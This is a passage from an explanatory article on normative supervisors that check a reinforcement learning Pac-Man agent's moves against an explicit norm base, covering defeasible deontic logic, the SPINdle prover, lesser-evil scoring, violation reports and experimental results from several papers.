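# Normative supervisors for reinforcement learning agents: checking actions against an explicit set of norms

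## Learned behaviour and written norms

A normative supervisor is a software module that checks a learning agent's actions against a written set of norms. The agent learned its behaviour by trial and error, so nobody wrote that behaviour down. The norms are kept separately in a list called the norm base, which people can read and edit. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced the module with an agent that plays a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which a norm forbids eating ghosts.

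A normative supervisor is a hybrid of two older approaches to making a machine behave acceptably. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes them as top-down and bottom-up. Top-down systems reason from explicit norms. People can inspect that reasoning, but it works poorly in large, uncertain environments. Bottom-up systems, which learn from data or penalties, handle such environments well but give no guarantee about exactly what they have learned.

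### An agent that learns from points

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a set of states, and in each state the agent can take certain actions. Each action moves the world to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and gives the agent a numerical reward, which can be negative. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Training aims to find the policy that collects the most reward over the long run.

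In Pac-Man, a state is roughly the position of everything in the maze, and the actions are the four directions plus stopping. The version discussed here comes from a teaching implementation at UC Berkeley. Its maze measures 20 × 11 cells and holds 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Two power pellets make the ghosts "scared" for 40 time steps, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them. An eaten ghost returns to the centre of the maze and is dangerous again.

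| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Clearing all the pellets (winning) | +500 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Colliding with an unscared ghost (losing) | −500 |
| Each time step | −1 |

The score cannot exceed 2170. The pellets bring 970 points, the win 500, and four ghost meals (two ghosts, once per power pellet) another 800, but clearing the maze takes at least 100 steps, and each step loses a point. A vegan Pac-Man, which eats no ghosts, can score at most 1370. This makes the game a useful test, because the norm conflicts with maximizing the score.

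The Pac-Man agents learn by Q-learning. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. After each move the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of future rewards, and the learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

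Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction where the Q-value of going north is 12 and the Q-value of going east is 4. The policy would pick north, but during training the agent sometimes acts at random, and this time it goes east and finds a pellet, for a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. The best action from the new cell has a Q-value of 20. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the bracket comes to 9 + 18 − 4 = 23, half of that is 11.5, and the Q-value of going east rises from 4 to 15.5. Next time the policy picks east. The update stores only the new Q-value, with no separate record of why it changed.

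The full maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent computes each one as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet or the number of ghosts one step away. The choice of features can greatly change the agent's behaviour. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trained two agents without norms and had each play 1000 games. The "hungry" agent had separate features for scared and unscared ghosts. It averaged 1607.6 points and ate about 1.7 ghosts per game. The "safe" agent had a single feature for both kinds, so it learned to avoid all ghosts. It averaged 1208.1 points and ate about 0.07 ghosts per game. The safe agent could not tell edible ghosts from dangerous ones, so its low count does not show that it had learned to be vegan.

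### What a norm is

Agents can break norms, unlike physical constraints. Pac-Man cannot move through a maze wall, but he can violate a prohibition. A logic of norms therefore has to represent both what is the case and what ought to be, and a violation is a mismatch between the two. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) sets out the distinctions that the supervisor relies on.

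A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something, usually under a condition, such as "at night, you must lock the door". A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another in some context. For example, driving at 65 km/h in a town counts as speeding. Constitutive norms provide much of the explanation for why an action is forbidden. If a hospital has one norm under which opening file X counts as violating a patient's privacy, and another that forbids violating privacy, anyone who reads both can see why staff may not open the file. A single norm forbidding staff to open file X would not give that reason.

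Permissions can be weak or strong. You have a weak permission to whistle in the street because no norm forbids it. A strong permission is an explicit exception to a prohibition. For example, traffic law in some places forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The difference matters when someone adds a new prohibition. A general ban on street noise would remove the weak permission to whistle, but a strong permission to whistle could remain as an exception to the ban.

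Exceptions of this kind call for defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides them. In Neufeld's example, a parent with a dying child in the car ought to speed to the hospital, although the law forbids speeding. Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, cannot describe the parent's position because, under one of its axioms, an act and its opposite cannot both be obligatory. Defeasible deontic logic, which the original supervisor uses, can represent both rules and rank one above the other.

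The last kind is the contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force only when someone has violated another obligation. For example, if you break a promise, you ought to apologise. The stock example in the literature is that you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently. Neufeld separates two readings. In the first, the second duty makes up for the breach, as when a library lets you keep a book late and pay the fine. In the other, which fits the murder example, the second duty only keeps a bad situation from being worse, and an agent should end up there only if it has no alternative.

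### Norms inside a reward

The typical way to teach a learning agent a norm, according to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), is to subtract points when the agent breaks it. This approach has at least three problems.

A penalty turns every norm into what the previous section called a library fine, because an agent that maximises reward will break the norm whenever it gains more than the penalty takes away. If Pac-Man loses 150 points for each ghost it eats, it still gains 50 points per ghost. With a penalty of 250, the agent stops eating ghosts for their own sake, but it will still eat one to avoid a collision that would lose it 500 points. The designer might accept that exception, but nobody decided on it, and it results only from the point values.

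Making the penalty very large sometimes provably works. Neufeld discusses a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that sets the weights so that every optimal policy is also ethical. The proof requires that there be a policy that never violates a norm. It is not clear what the method guarantees when no such policy exists, which is exactly when contrary-to-duty obligations would matter.

The second problem is that the reasons for an action are lost. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that such an agent can offer no justification beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". Their deeper objection is that a single number cannot keep separate considerations distinct. If you break a dinner promise to save a drowning child, the promise still explains why you owe your friend an apology, but a reward that adds the two considerations together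 records only their total.

Someone also has to decide which actions to penalise in which states. In the red-light example, Neufeld counts four norms: the prohibition on proceeding, the permission to turn right when safe, a constitutive norm under which turning right counts as proceeding, and another under which moving within a metre of an object counts as unsafe. Whether a given turn complies depends on all four together. Listing every forbidden combination of state and action by hand soon becomes unmanageable, and the finished list would no longer show which norm each entry came from.

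The third problem is that norms are hard to revise once they are part of the reward. They shape every Q-value, and Neufeld and colleagues point out that each revision means training the policy again from scratch. This takes only 250 games for their Pac-Man, but it is a serious burden when a system is expensive to train and its owner must retest it each time.

### Pac-Man learns from examples

The vegan Pac-Man originated in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019), which did not use a supervisor. The team, largely at IBM Research, wanted an agent to learn norms that nobody had written down. They gave it only examples of good behaviour, in 100 demonstrations of Pac-Man playing well and leaving ghosts alone.

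From these, the team inferred a reward using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would best explain some observed behaviour. The inferred reward gave a small positive weight to eating pellets, a larger one to winning, and a very large negative weight to eating ghosts. The team then trained a constraint policy on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, and separately trained a reward policy on the normal game score.

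A third component, the orchestrator, chooses which of the two policies to follow at each step. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of a few options gives the highest reward in which circumstances, and its only input is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Its reward is a weighted sum of the constraint objective, with weight λ, and the game objective, with weight 1 − λ, and each term includes the value of the next state. The orchestrator always chooses the reward policy when λ = 0 and the constraint policy when λ = 1.

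Over 100 games, the constraint policy alone averaged 1268.5 points, not far below the ceiling of 1370, and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The reward policy averaged 1675.9 points. For moderate values of λ above a threshold, the orchestrator learned to use the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, switch to the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and then switch back. This is sensible because the norm can be broken only while a ghost is scared.

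The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22, which illustrates the price problem. The team rescaled the learned weights to match the size of the game's own rewards, which puts the penalty for eating a ghost at roughly 930 points against the 200 it earns. On those immediate rewards alone, the two sides balance at a λ of about 0.18. The observed tipping point is a little higher, presumably because the orchestrator also counts later rewards and penalties. Whether the agent avoids eating ghosts therefore depends on which side of a narrow band λ is set.

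The demonstrations came from another agent, not from human players. The team trained this agent with a penalty of 1000 points per ghost, had it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error, and recorded its games. They say that a real application would need human examples, because in that case nobody could write the penalty down in advance. The experiment shows that an agent can recover a simple norm from clean examples, but gives much less evidence that it can do so from messy ones.

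The longer 2018 version, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, explains that the team could have merged the two rewards into one, but kept two policies so that an observer can see which is in control at any moment. This is more transparent than a single blended policy, but the observer still cannot identify the norm that the constraint policy follows. Neufeld and colleagues object that the ethical reasoning remains partly implicit, that the agent does not justify its choices, and that it is unclear how the method would stay transparent with a more complex set of norms. Knoks and Slavkovik add that even the constraint policy is not purely about the norm, because its reward combines points for pellets and winning with the penalty for ghosts.

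### Where a supervisor can stand

A supervisor stores that norm as a line of text and can apply it in two places. The first is the control loop of a trained agent, where the supervisor filters the available actions just before the policy chooses, so that the policy chooses only among those that comply. This leaves the learned behaviour unchanged, and changes to the norm base take effect without retraining.

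The supervisor can also be placed in the training loop, where it evaluates the agent's actions and its verdicts become a second learning signal alongside the game score. Nobody has to list all the forbidden combinations of state and action, because a theorem prover works them out from the norms as they come up. The agent can also learn to plan around a violation several moves ahead, which a filter on the next move cannot do. The drawback is that the norms are again part of what the agent has learned, so revising a norm means training again. Neufeld tested both arrangements, found both effective but flawed, and concluded that they work best together.

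## Vegan Pac-Man: filtering each action before the policy chooses

Neufeld and colleagues built the original supervisor in 2021. It runs in the control loop of a trained Pac-Man agent. If moving north could lead to eating a ghost, the supervisor removes "north" from the list of possible actions, and the policy chooses the best remaining action.

### One pass of the control loop

Pac-Man goes through the same sequence at every time step:

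1. A localisation module works out the current state and the possible actions. It leaves out moves into walls, so the supervisor never has to reason about walls.
2. The supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the list of possible actions. Its front-end translator turns these into facts in a logical language.
3. Its back-end translator adds the norm base, rewritten as rules in the same language.
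4. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives what follows from the facts and rules, including which actions the norms forbid.
5. The supervisor deletes the forbidden actions and passes the rest to the policy.
6. The policy picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

Neufeld writes the supervised policy as

π_N(s) = the action a in A_N(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

Here A_N(s) is the set of compliant actions in state s, or the set of lesser-evil actions if no action complies. The next section covers lesser-evil actions.

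The supervisor needs no model of how an action will change the maze. It uses only the current facts and whatever game mechanics people have put in the norm base, so in principle it could be used with a quite different agent. It does need those facts to be accurate. The Pac-Man program has the ghosts' exact positions, but a robot would have to estimate such things from its sensors, and errors in those estimates would lead to wrong verdicts.

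### Rules that give way to other rules

SPINdle works in defeasible deontic logic. The version used here comes from Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*. A collection of facts and rules in this logic is a defeasible theory, written

D = ⟨F, R_O, R_C, >⟩

F is the set of facts, R_O is the set of regulative rules, and R_C is the set of constitutive rules. The symbol > is the superiority relation, which specifies which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

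Each rule has a list of conditions, an arrow and a conclusion. The arrow shows how firmly the conclusion follows.

| Kind of rule | Arrow | Effect when its conditions hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict rule | → | Establishes its conclusion without exception |
| Defeasible rule | ⇒ | Establishes its conclusion unless another rule prevents it |
| Defeater | ⇝ | Blocks the opposite conclusion, but establishes nothing itself |

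The letter after the arrow shows whether a rule is constitutive (C) or regulative (O). O(x) means that x is obligatory and ¬x means "not x", so O(¬x) prohibits x.

Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with a rule about driving and an exception to it:

- r1: weekend, air pollution ⇒O ¬use car
- r2: weekend, emergency ⇝O use car

The exception r2 is a defeater because it is meant as a permission, which lifts the ban in an emergency without obliging anyone to drive. Suppose the law forbids U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign permits them. If the exception were an obligation that outranked the ban, every driver at such a sign would have to make a U-turn.

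To prove that something, call it p, is obligatory, the prover goes through three steps:

1. It finds an argument for p, meaning a strict or defeasible rule that concludes p and whose conditions all hold.
2. It collects the counter-arguments, which are all the rules that conclude ¬p, including defeaters.
3. It tries to rebut each counter-argument. It succeeds if one of the counter-argument's conditions fails, or if some applicable rule for p outranks it.

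If every rebuttal succeeds, SPINdle marks the obligation +∂O p, meaning that it holds defeasibly. If the proof fails, the mark is −∂O p.

The law forbids driving on a polluted Saturday if p, "¬use car", can be proved. The argument for p is r1, and the only counter-argument is r2. Without an emergency, r2 does not apply, so the ban holds. In an emergency, r2 applies and no rule outranks it, so the proof fails and driving is permitted. If the city council added r1 > r2 to the theory, the ban would hold even in an emergency.

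The logic is designed to derive neither of two conflicting norms unless one is ranked above the other. Governatori and colleagues describe a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another obliges them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking, the prover derives neither the ban nor the obligation in an emergency, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. Whoever writes a norm base therefore has to look for such conflicts, because a new obligation added without a ranking can cancel an existing prohibition.

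### A scared ghost two cells to the north

Suppose that Pac-Man is at (2,3), a scared ghost is at (2,5), and there is a wall to the south. The other ghost is far away. The localisation module gives four possible actions: North, East, West and Stop. The front-end translator produces three relevant facts:

- pacman(2,3)
- ghost(2,5)
- scared(ghost)

The norm base has one regulative norm, which has no conditions and so always applies:

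- vegan: ⇒O ¬eat(ghost)

Neufeld and colleagues made this a defeasible rule as a precaution, so that they could add exceptions later.

"Eat" is not among Pac-Man's actions, so constitutive norms have to connect eating with moving. The back-end translator supplies these two:

- range: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) →C inNorthRange
- strategy: scared(ghost), inNorthRange, O(¬eat(ghost)) ⇒O ¬North

The range rule reflects the fact that a move north would put Pac-Man at (2,4), one step from the ghost. A ghost is in range of a move if it is at most one step from the cell where the move would end. The 2022 article gives this distance as 1, which, read literally, excludes a ghost in the destination cell itself. The 2021 wording, "one or fewer cells", includes it.

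SPINdle can now work through the theory:

1. Both conditions of the range rule are facts, and the rule is strict, so inNorthRange holds.
2. The vegan rule is an argument for O(¬eat(ghost)). A counter-argument would have to be a rule that concludes "eat", and there is none. The prohibition on eating the ghost therefore holds.
3. All three conditions of the strategy rule now hold, which gives an argument for O(¬North). Again there is no counter-argument, so SPINdle marks +∂O ¬North.
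4. Going east or west would leave Pac-Man three steps from the ghost, and stopping would leave it two steps away. The ghost is not in range of any of these actions, so the prover derives no prohibition on them.

The policy then chooses from the three remaining actions. The Q-values below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Q-value (invented) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 240 | Forbidden |
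| East | 95 | Compliant |
| West | 80 | Compliant |
| Stop | 60 | Compliant |

Without the supervisor, Pac-Man would go north, where the ghost is worth 200 points. With it, Pac-Man goes east.

Reading the derivation backwards shows why Pac-Man did not go north. The supervisor removed North because the norms forbid eating ghosts, the ghost was scared, and a move north would have brought Pac-Man within reach of it. Pac-Man's choice of east over west still depends entirely on the learned Q-values, so the derivation does not explain it.

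The translator turns the norm "moving north counts as eating the ghost" into a strategy rule that derives a prohibition on going north from a prohibition on eating the ghost. A direct translation would be a rule from North to eat, but SPINdle could not use that rule to derive the prohibition on going north, because it reasons only from conditions to conclusions.

### How much risk counts as eating a ghost

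In the example, if Pac-Man moves north, he eats the ghost only if the ghost moves towards him. Pac-Man cannot know where the ghost will go, so Neufeld and colleagues use what they call a "cautious" model of action. If an action could reasonably lead to a violation, the supervisor treats it as a violation.

A scared ghost can therefore rule out more than one action. For Pac-Man at (2,3), with no walls nearby, the range rule has these effects:

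| Position of the scared ghost | Actions ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| (2,4), the next cell north | North, Stop |
| (2,5), two cells north | North |
| (3,4), diagonally north-east | North, East |
| Three or more steps away | None |

Stopping next to a ghost is ruled out because the ghost might walk into Pac-Man, which also counts as eating it.

This caution excludes some harmless moves. According to Neufeld, the ghosts keep going forward until they reach an intersection, where they choose a direction at random. A ghost heading north along a corridor from (2,5) would not turn back, so Pac-Man could safely move behind it. The supervisor forbids the move anyway because it receives the ghost's position but not its heading.

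Deciding how much risk to accept is an ethical choice, and the range rule at least makes that choice explicit. Someone who thought the rule too strict could narrow the range to the destination cell.

The separation is incomplete, because the vegan norm is a line of text but the translator's code generates the range rules. An auditor would have to check that code as well. Neufeld acknowledges that translating norms into formal rules can introduce errors. If a range rule were faulty, the prover could clear an action that leads straight to a ghost, even though its inferences were valid.

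### From the prover's conclusions to a list of actions

To produce the filtered list, the supervisor starts with every possible action, runs SPINdle once on the current theory, and deletes each action a for which the prover has derived +∂O ¬a. Neufeld proves that the resulting set is always either empty or made up only of compliant actions. The proof applies to the norms as translated, so it does not rule out the translation errors just described.

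The procedure detects a violation only when the prover can derive a ban on the action itself. This is enough for the vegan norm, but it cannot handle some ordinary norms. Suppose a norm obliged Pac-Man to leave a junction, and going east and going west both counted as leaving. Either move should be acceptable. But the obligation would affect Pac-Man's choice only if the rules turned it into two obligations, one to go east and one to go west. Pac-Man can take only one action at a time, so the supervisor treats an obligation to take one action as a prohibition on all the others, and the two obligations would contradict each other.

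Neufeld's dissertation adds an alternative procedure that avoids this. It assumes in turn that Pac-Man performs each action, and looks for anything that is obligatory but does not hold. Going east fulfils the obligation to leave the junction, but stopping does not, so the supervisor deletes Stop. This method also lets people write "moving north counts as eating the ghost" in the natural direction. However, it needs a separate run of the prover for every possible action, up to five per time step in Pac-Man. The experiments with the full maze used the other procedure, which needs only one run. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) later analysed and improved the techniques for using the supervisor.

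### The time each check takes

In the vegan games, SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds, and at most 97 milliseconds, to reach its conclusions on an ordinary laptop. In the rare states with no compliant action, comparing the remaining options took another 45.6 milliseconds on average.

The checks are fast partly because the supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which the time needed to derive all of a theory's conclusions grows only in proportion to the theory's size. Many other deontic logics can express more, but few have a usable theorem prover.

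The theories were also small, rarely exceeding 50 rules, because the back-end translator writes only the rules that apply to the current positions and discards them at the next step. The logic has no variables, so a condition such as "any ghost one step from the destination" needs a separate rule for each combination of positions. A maze of 220 cells, with five actions, five ghost positions in range of each action and two ghosts, would need up to 11,000 range rules. SPINdle can process thousands of rules in under three seconds, but that would still be a long wait before every move.

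Neufeld and colleagues still call the overhead substantial and expect the approach to suit applications where transparency and oversight matter more than speed. For a system with deadlines, the maximum is more important than the average, and here the maximum was almost 90 times the average.

### A thousand games with the vegan norm

In the 2022 article, Neufeld and colleagues compared the ghost-avoiding "safe" agent, the ghost-eating "hungry" agent and an agent that moves at random. Each played 1000 games with the supervisor and 1000 without it.

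| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Highest score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No | 0% | −445.44 | −111 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Random | Yes | 0% | −449.13 | −166 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Safe | No | 90.5% | 1208.11 | 1544 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | Yes | 91.4% | 1216.67 | 1547 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Hungry | No | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 2141 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
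| Hungry | Yes | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 1708 | 0.023 | 0.02 |

The hungry agent is the better test because its policy conflicts with the norm. It ate about 1740 ghosts in 1000 games without the supervisor and 43 with it, a fall of more than 97%. It won just as often, but its average score fell by about 400 points. Roughly 340 of those points came from eating fewer ghosts. Most of the rest presumably came from detours, since the agent loses a point for every extra step.

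The supervisor also reduced the number of ghosts the safe agent ate from 67 to 20, without lowering its score. The agent's win rate rose by almost a percentage point, but a difference that small over 1000 games could easily be chance. We can learn little from the random agent, because it lost every game and hardly ever ate a ghost even without the supervisor.

These figures are close to those for the agent that learned the norm from demonstrations, so the supervisor doesn't appear to improve compliance. Its advantages are that people can read the norm it enforces and that it works with a policy trained without regard to that norm.

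The supervisor can reduce performance much more on a smaller grid. Neufeld also tested a miniature game with a 5 × 3 grid, one ghost and 11 pellets. Over 1000 games, the supervised agent ate no ghosts, compared with 0.851 per game without the supervisor. But it won only 46.6% of its games instead of 68.5%, and its average score fell from 441.71 to 25.22. Neufeld suggests this is probably because such a small grid has few safe places. Each deleted action then removes a larger share of Pac-Man's ways to survive.

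The vegan norm requires little of the logic because it is a single prohibition with no exceptions. The theorem prover has no counter-arguments to resolve, and a few lines of ordinary code could filter the same moves. Neufeld and colleagues conceded in 2021 that the game offers limited opportunities to work with meaningful norms. The games do show that a theorem prover can check actions during play quickly enough for the game to continue.

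In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, another team (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) kept the Pac-Man framework but replaced the SPINdle prover with an answer set programming solver, which looks for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules of a program. They wrote norms as weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty, so it looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty.

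With Hatschka and colleagues' supervisor, the agent won 91.2% of 1000 vegan games, with an average score of 1217. It ate 0.013 blue and 0.018 orange ghosts per game, or 31 ghosts in total. They count this as an improvement, but the difference between 31 ghosts and 43 could be chance. The gain in speed is clearer, with an average running time, presumably per game, of 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the SPINdle version.

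The team encoded the norm against eating ghosts directly as bans on moving towards scared ghosts, and left the act of eating out of the working program. Someone who reads those rules can see which moves they forbid, but has to infer that the purpose is to avoid eating ghosts. A supervisor's transparency therefore depends on how its designers write the norms, as well as on keeping the norms separate from the policy.

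The number of test games also matters. In the 2021 paper, the hungry agent with the supervisor ate no ghosts in 100 games, and Neufeld and colleagues reported full compliance. In 2022, over 1000 games, the supervised hungry agent ate an average of 0.023 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ghosts per game. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because at that rate 100 games with no ghosts eaten would be unusual. The agents also differed, since the earlier one had apparently trained on only 100 games, not 250. Either way, a clean record over 100 games did not guarantee full compliance. Neufeld examined the supervisor's records of the later games and found that each time the agent ate a ghost, no compliant action had been available.

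## Trapped Pac-Man: the lesser evil, the violation report and the revised rules

Sometimes the norms forbid every action that Pac-Man could take. If he is in a corridor with scared ghosts close by on both sides, going east, going west and stopping could each lead to eating a ghost. Filtering would then leave the policy with an empty list. Alcaraz names such situations among the things that systems based on explicit norms often handle badly. The original supervisor passes the actions it ranks as least bad to the policy and stores a record of the situation, which people can use to revise the norms.

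### Scoring the forbidden actions

The ranking relies on a log that SPINdle keeps. SPINdle marks a rule as discarded if one of its conditions fails, and as applied if its conditions hold and its conclusion follows. It marks a rule as defeated if the conditions hold but a fact or a stronger rule contradicts the conclusion.

The supervisor takes each possible action in turn and goes through four steps:

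1. It adds a fact to the theory stating that the action is obligatory, such as O(North).
2. It runs SPINdle on the enlarged theory.
3. It ignores the conclusions and counts the applied and defeated rules in the log.
4. It subtracts the second count from the first:

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor adds O(North) as a fact so that it can count the rules that forbid going north, not because Pac-Man ought to go that way. A fact overrides any defeasible rule that contradicts it, so each of those rules appears in the log as defeated. This works only if the norms are defeasible rules, which is another reason not to write them as strict ones.

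The lesser-evil actions are those with the highest score. If several tie, the supervisor passes them all to the policy, which chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas. His principle favours the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

This scoring took 45.6 milliseconds on average in the vegan games, about 40 times as long as an ordinary check. Individual cases ranged from 15 to 114 milliseconds. SPINdle runs at most five times, once per action, so the extra runs explain only part of the difference.

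The score does little to help a trapped vegan Pac-Man. Neufeld reports that in these games all the available actions received the same score, so the policy chose among them. The hungry policy was trained with a reward of 200 points for eating a scared ghost, so it may head for one. The score also doesn't reflect how likely Pac-Man is to eat a ghost. Moving into a ghost's cell and stopping next to it count equally, because the range rule treats both as eating the ghost.

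### One norm written as two rules

A score that counts rules depends on how people divide their norms into rules. The following example is constructed. Pac-Man is in a corridor that runs east to west, with a scared blue ghost in the next cell to the west and a scared orange ghost two cells to the east. Three rules forbid his three possible actions:

- west: ⇒O ¬West
- stop: ⇒O ¬Stop
- east: ⇒O ¬East

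The full theory would also contain other rules, but they would apply in every run and add the same number to each score. Suppose someone writes the east rule a second time under another name.

| Assumed action | Score with three rules | Score with the east rule written twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Stop | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| East | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The copy forbids nothing new, yet it breaks the tie. East was as good as the other actions and is now the worst.

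Neufeld uses this effect deliberately in a norm base called "Unfair Vegan", which still forbids eating either ghost but has an extra rule against eating the blue one. Over 1000 games, the agent ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 blue and 20 orange without the extra rule. It ate both blue ghosts in dead ends, where there was no orange ghost to eat instead.

The same effect could arise by accident. A car's norm base might have one rule against hitting pedestrians and three separate rules against leaving the lane, crossing a solid line and driving on the pavement. If the car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve onto the pavement, hitting the pedestrian defeats one rule and swerving defeats three. The score therefore favours hitting the pedestrian because the rules about lanes are more detailed, although nobody decided that this was the lesser evil.

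Neufeld acknowledges that there is no general proof that this score selects the action with the fewest violations. The dissertation's alternative procedure, which assumes that Pac-Man performs each action in turn, uses a different score that does have such a proof. It counts the things that would be obligatory but not the case if Pac-Man took the action. Copying a rule doesn't change this count, because both copies require the same thing. But the alternative score would not help the pedestrian, since the three driving rules require three different things.

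Hatschka and colleagues make the priorities explicit by giving each weak constraint a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight of the constraints violated at the highest level before it considers the next. In their example, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but a child needs emergency help. The duty to help is at level 3 and the promise is at level 2, so no number of broken promises could outweigh the duty to help the child. Within a level, the weights are summed, so several small duties can add up to a large one. Someone still has to choose the weights and levels, but a reader can find them in the norm base and dispute them.

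### Where the norms forbid everything

Neufeld and colleagues give a proof that vegan Pac-Man can lack a compliant action in only two kinds of position. Stop is always possible and no cell has walls on all four sides, so they work through the cases by the number of open directions.

| Open directions | Kind of place | What leaves no compliant action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Dead end | A scared ghost in the next cell |
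| Two | Corridor or corner | A scared ghost within reach on each side |
| Three or four | Junction | Nothing, according to the proof |

In a dead end, one ghost is enough to trap Pac-Man because it rules out both stopping and the only way out. In a corridor or corner, it takes two ghosts, and at least one must be in the next cell. If both were two cells away, Pac-Man could comply by standing still.

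The argument that two ghosts cannot block three directions at a junction assumes that each ghost blocks only one. Under the range rule, a ghost on an open diagonal blocks two. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) with a wall to the south, one scared ghost at (1,3) and the other at (3,4). The first ghost rules out West and Stop. The second is one step from both (2,4) and (3,3), so it rules out North and East. No compliant action remains, although three directions are open.

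The proof therefore has a gap at junctions with three open directions. It holds at junctions with four, because stopping is ruled out only if a ghost is in the next cell, and such a ghost blocks only one direction. The other ghost can block at most two more, which leaves one free.

The counterexample needs an open block of cells two wide and two high. Most of the maze is narrow corridors, but the ghosts' pen in the centre of the standard Berkeley maze appears to include such a block. Even so, the position must be rare. Neufeld and colleagues examined the records of their vegan games and found that the vast majority of violations involved a ghost on each side of Pac-Man. The only exception was one dead end in two thousand games.

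### What a violation report contains

Those records are the violation reports. The supervisor writes one whenever it finds no compliant action. Neufeld and colleagues describe the report as a timestamped file with a representation of the current game state. It lists the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the possible actions, and the lesser-evil actions that the supervisor sent back.

Neufeld replays a report by resubmitting the stored state to the supervisor, which rebuilds the theory and derives its conclusions again. Anyone can then see which rules applied and why each action was forbidden, so auditors could use the reports as evidence. To reproduce the original verdict, the owner must have kept a copy of the norm base as it was at the time, because a later revision could change the result.

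The number of reports can differ from the number of ghosts eaten. The supervisor writes a report before the move plays out, and a ghost that could have reached Pac-Man may then turn away. When the team changed the norm, they also found cases where Pac-Man ate a forbidden ghost but the supervisor wrote no report.

### Vegetarian Pac-Man and the power pellet

Vegetarian Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. The vegan norm consists of two rules, one for each colour of ghost, so the simplest revision is to delete the rule against eating orange ghosts. Another revision keeps the general ban and adds a strong permission to eat orange ghosts. Neufeld tried both and found that they produced the same behaviour.

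Another variant requires Pac-Man to eat an orange ghost whenever one is in range. The new rule contradicts the general ban, so Neufeld ranked it above the rule that extends the ban to orange ghosts. The published table gives an average of 0.034 orange ghosts eaten per game, which is surprisingly low for an agent required to eat them. The figure is probably a misprint, because the average score of 1343.5 is almost identical to that of a vegetarian agent that ate 0.79 per game.

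In the first vegetarian test, the agent trained on 100 games and then played another 100. It won 94% of them, scored 1413.8 on average, and ate 79 orange ghosts and one blue one. Being caught between two ghosts could not have forced Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, because he was free to eat the orange one. A dead end could have forced him to, but that would have produced a violation report, and there was none. The team investigated the missing report and found a case that nobody had foreseen.

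Pac-Man and the blue ghost had moved into the cell of a power pellet at the same time. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not scared. The rule that connects moving with eating requires a scared ghost, so it did not apply, and the move passed as compliant. The game then went through its own sequence:

1. Pac-Man entered the cell and ate the power pellet.
2. The game changed the ghost's state to scared.
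3. Only then did the game work out who had eaten whom, and it decided in Pac-Man's favour.

Neufeld and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, the move violated no norm in the norm base. They compare Pac-Man to an agent that commits to an action it believes is acceptable, after which circumstances change. Still, anyone who read "Pac-Man must not eat blue ghosts" and watched the game would say he had broken the rule. The fault lies in the constitutive norms, which define eating by the ghost's state before the move.

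The case also shows that the reports can miss violations. The supervisor uses the same rules to prevent violations and to detect them, so a gap in those rules affects both. The team noticed the problem only because the game kept its own count of the ghosts eaten.

### The danger rule and the evidence for it

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues counted four points in the maze where vegetarian Pac-Man might be unable to comply, given the information available to him. They defined these points as "danger" and added a norm against entering them:

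- avoid: ⇒O ¬enter(danger)

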